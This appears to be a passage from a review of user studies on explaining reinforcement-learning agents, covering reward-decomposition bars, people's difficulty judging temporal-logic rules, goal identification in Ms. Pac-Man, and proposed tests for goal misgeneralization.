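For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues decided what each agent preferred by watching it play several games and examining its Q-values. They could not rely on the reward values, because a maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent with the standard reward concentrates on them, although each is worth 1 point, a power pill is worth 5 and a ghost at least 20. However, the reward bars display the same Q-values, so the people who saw them had access to some of the evidence used to set the correct answers.

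Both papers trained their agents with HRA, so each bar is calculated as if the agent will later pursue only one part of the reward. The agent adds these numbers up to choose an action, so they are a fair guide to its preferences, but they can be inaccurate predictions of the rewards it will collect. Someone who used the bars to predict the car's later behaviour could be misled even if they read them correctly.

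### Can people tell what a rule allows?

Many researchers consider temporal logic readable because its predicates have plain meanings and its operators have exact definitions. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable. Three cited social-science research to support the claim, and none had anyone other than its authors interpret a rule.

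Siu, Leahy and Mann then tested 62 people. Most came from the general public, and some had training in formal methods, the field that temporal logic belongs to. Each person judged 30 STL rules for a game of capture the flag, in which the blue agent has to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red agents. A rule was valid if every plan that obeyed it would win. If it wasn't valid, participants had to decide whether no plan could obey it or some plan that obeyed it would lose.

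Suppose a rule requires blue to bring the flag home within 20 steps and to stay away from red for the first 10. Someone can easily find a winning plan that obeys this rule. But blue could also run into red at step 11 while obeying the rule, so the rule is invalid.

On average, people got 45 percent of their answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33 percent, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent, because half of the rules were valid.

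The participants tended to judge rules valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This habit is dangerous in a safety check because people would approve rules under which a robot can fail.

The rules appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. The 13 people who knew the field well were very confident, and equally so whether their answers were right or wrong.

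### Practice with examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants played a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent. Two groups had to steer the agent across the grid before they answered. They had to produce three winning runs that obeyed a rule to call it valid, or one losing run that obeyed it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program rejected any run that broke the rule. A third group answered without steering the agent.

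| Group | Correct (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no checking | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Examples, with checking | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

The overall average was 65 percent, and the groups did not differ significantly. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up, and analysed four separately because they had thought aloud. That left only 13 to 15 people in each group, so the study would probably have missed an improvement of less than about 11 points. Leaving out those who gave up may also have raised all the averages.

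When people's example runs were not checked, 34 percent broke the rule. But when the rule was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have produced runs that obeyed it. They apparently understood the rule well enough to find winning runs, then concluded from those runs that it was safe.

One participant took a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Falsification programs search for failures in much the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could use robustness to find runs that only just satisfy a rule, and show them to the person checking it.

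### Reading a rule and using it

People also misunderstand individual LTL operators. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied how students and researchers translate between LTL and English and how they decide whether a particular run satisfies a formula. The two groups made similar mistakes, and writing formulas caused the most errors.

One misconception concerns "until". The formula "gripper closed until at the slot" requires the robot to reach the slot eventually. Some people seem to think the robot could also satisfy it by keeping its gripper closed forever. *Little Tricky Logic* describes a sign of this belief: people add "and eventually at the slot" to a formula that already requires it.

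Siu and colleagues report that participants generally translated formulas into English well. This fits with their own experiment, where the English text did not help, since someone can know what each part of a rule means and still not work out which runs it permits. They also cite a study of students on a course that used Z, another formal language. The students interpreted 89 percent of the symbols correctly, but only 63 percent of the incomplete operations.

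These results apply most directly to engineers who check a rule before they give it to a robot. Someone who reads a formula as an explanation may have an easier task, because they may only want to know what the robot usually does. But if they use it to predict whether the robot could ever hit something, they face the same difficulty as the participants in these experiments.

### Would shorter rules be easier?

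Hurley and colleagues used rules with 43 to 97 symbols. TLNet's explanations usually contain two to four predicates, and a typical one for capture the flag has about eight symbols if each predicate and operator counts as one. A defender of temporal logic could reasonably argue that people who failed at long rules might understand short ones.

The existing evidence only weakly supports this reply. Siu and colleagues used shorter rules, of 17 to 49 symbols, and people still did badly. Length had no significant effect in either study, although Siu and colleagues noticed a slight tendency for people to make more errors on longer rules. *RESTL* (2025), which trains a language model to turn English into STL, reports that people preferred its formulas because they were more concise and readable. But such ratings may not show which formulas help people more, since the COViz participants preferred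 explanations that helped them less.

A short rule can also be hard to use, even if it is easy to read. For example, TLNet's usual formula for the agent that guards its flag has no condition on whether blue keeps away from red, which a reader might want to know. A rule with fewer conditions permits more kinds of behaviour, and people in the first experiment were worst at noticing when a rule permitted failure. Neither experiment tested whether people understand the weights in TLNet's formulas, or that "always" in them can mean "nearly always".

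Nobody appears to have tested formulas as short as TLNet's with people. Researchers could start with two of its capture-the-flag agents, the one that guards its flag and the one that avoids its opponent. They could give people both formulas and a new recording, and ask which of the two agents it shows.

### Recognising an agent that wants something odd

In their 2025 study, Towers and colleagues included an agent with a goal that people would not expect. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, with rewards for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as quickly as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from these four options, with four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

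- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing its next action
- a saliency map

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
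| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

People who read about the agent's next action were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers, yet those answers were hardly better than guessing, which would score 25 percent. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not match their accuracy either.

Here a behaviour-based explanation did better than a reward-based one, the opposite of what Septon and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the summary of expected rewards showed their size and timing but not what they were for, so people had to work that out. They managed this mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which they identified 50.5 percent of the time and which was the only agent whose expected rewards were negative. If this is right, much of the success of reward bars comes from their labels, and the bars would help a developer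 less when the reward has no natural parts to label.

Videos of the life-losing agent misled many people. Of 100 answers, 45 were correct, 28 were that the agent was hunting pills and ghosts, and 21 were that it was trying to survive. However, all four agents were doing what their rewards encouraged, and the researchers again used the reward as the correct answer. The videos also came from training. For an agent with a misgeneralized goal, such as the CoinRun agent, training videos would show the situations in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to similar behaviour.

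### Tests with faulty agents

A few recent studies have given people faulty agents. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes how people tried to find what triggered the faults in the cars built to test ASQ-IT, the system that finds clips on request. Eight participants used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS films. The researchers mainly wanted to see how people used the system, and 13 people are too few to compare the two methods reliably. The researchers also created the faults deliberately, so no car had learned a wrong goal in training.

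*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, 37 of whom received explanations. The participants had to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected or undesirable. Knowing this is useful to a user, but an agent can respond to the right features and still pursue the wrong goal.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) had people teach a real robot arm whose learned reward was faulty. It compared the demonstrations people gave after watching the arm act with those they gave after an explanation of which features its reward left uncertain. The researchers trained a new reward on each person's demonstrations and measured how well the behaviour it favoured scored on the true reward. This tests whether an explanation helps people repair a robot, which is more informative than asking whether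 they liked the explanation. But the arm was following its faulty reward, so the experiment concerns reward misspecification.

Nobody appears to have run a similar test for goal misgeneralization. Two CoinRun agents would be enough, one trained with the coin always at the wall and one with the coin in random places. Participants would see explanations of both agents and predict where each would go when the coin was somewhere new. Both agents have the same reward formula, so quoting it in the explanations couldn't help participants tell them apart.
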